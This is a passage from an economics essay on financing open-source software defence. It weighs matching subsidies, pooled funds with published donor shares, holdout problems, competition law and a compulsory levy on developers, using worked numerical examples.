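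The form of the subsidy seems to matter as well. In *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, Clochard, Dey and colleagues (2025) combined results from 26 experimental papers and found that for each 1 percent cut in the cost of giving, the charity's receipts rose by 2.44 percent under matching and 0.73 percent under refunds. In theory, a one-for-one match and a 50 percent refund should have the same effect, because both halve the cost of getting a dollar to a charity. The gap was smaller outside the laboratory, and correcting for unpublished results lowered the overall response. Taken literally, the matching figure means that a one-for-one match raises receipts by about 122 percent. Receipts would rise by 100 percent if donors changed nothing, so donors' own giving goes up by only about a tenth.

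All this evidence is about individuals, mostly giving small amounts. Karlan and List left out people who had previously given more than $1,000. Companies appear in this research mainly as donors who match other people's gifts. A company's finance staff would probably notice that a match and a refund of the same value are equivalent, so the company may respond to both in the same way. It is unknown whether a company would give more because of a match.

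### Pooled funds with published shares

A pooled fund can stop donors from funding the same work twice and can spend their money on what recipients lack, such as maintainers' wages, but it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to contribute.

Publishing each donor's share gives donors a reason to pay if looking mean would hurt their business. Suppose the three developers promise $15 million, $3 million and $2 million, with no refund clause, and the first and third have paid. If the second developer keeps its $3 million, it loses about $1 million worth of defence and comes out $2 million ahead. It will pay if a public default would cost it more than $2 million in customers, staff or goodwill. A default could easily cost that much for a company that sells to governments. But in a fund fifty times as large, the developer would come out $100 million ahead by defaulting, and the harm to its reputation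 might be no greater.

Published shares also need a common unit. A fund can't pool usage credits like cash, and their list price may be far above the donor's cost. The fund could count only cash towards each share and accept credits as an extra, or ask an auditor to value the credits at the donor's cost.

### Why a good agreement may still fail

Firms that stay out are the hardest problem. If the second developer refuses to sign the 15, 3 and 2 deal, the first and third still gain by raising their joint spending to $14 million. The second then benefits from this spending without contributing, and is about $0.9 million better off than if it had signed. It will sign only if it believes the others would otherwise cancel, even though cancelling would hurt them. An independent body that holds the pledges and must return them if any developer refuses makes the threat to cancel more believable,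 but the two willing developers could still start a smaller fund afterwards.

The pledges must also be enforceable. A donor that pays cash in advance can't default, but companies seldom pay several years ahead, and defence needs money every year. The pledges that followed Heartbleed lasted three years.

Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals on prices and output. A joint cash grant to repair open-source code should raise few concerns, but an agreement on how much free or discounted model access each developer will offer comes much closer to fixing prices. An independent nonprofit could set each developer's share and collect the figures confidentially, though it would have to publish the results without revealing the developers' costs.

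Adding more members would increase the achievable total more than a better contract between developers would. In the example, the best total for any group equals the sum of its members' stakes. If large banks and cloud companies with a combined stake of 40 joined the three developers, the best total would be 60, three times that of the developers alone. Some large users, such as JPMorganChase, have already joined Akrites. But each new member can also hold out for the others to pay, and millions of households will never sign an agreement.

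### A compulsory levy

A levy on developers, or on the wider group of firms that benefit, would bind the companies that stay out of a voluntary arrangement and would not need everyone's consent. In the example, a rough rate is enough. Moving from 10 to the efficient 200 brings society a net gain of $409 million. A levy that funded only 100 would achieve 91 percent of that gain, and one that overshot to 400 would achieve 85 percent. The usual objection to a levy is that a government can't set the rate correctly. Silva notes that it could in principle impose the best contribution on each party, but doesn't know their preferences. This objection is much stronger if the true efficient level is close to what developers already give.

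Political capture could do more damage than a wrong levy rate, since developers might lobby for exemptions or for rules that spend the proceeds on their own products. If half of a $200 million levy protected nobody, the net gain would fall to about $270 million. A levy would probably also reduce voluntary giving. Hall found in laboratory games that voluntary contributions were less likely to succeed when a tax would pay for the good if they failed. In the example, giving could fall by at most the $10 million that the first developer gives alone, or the $20 million that all three might give under a working agreement.
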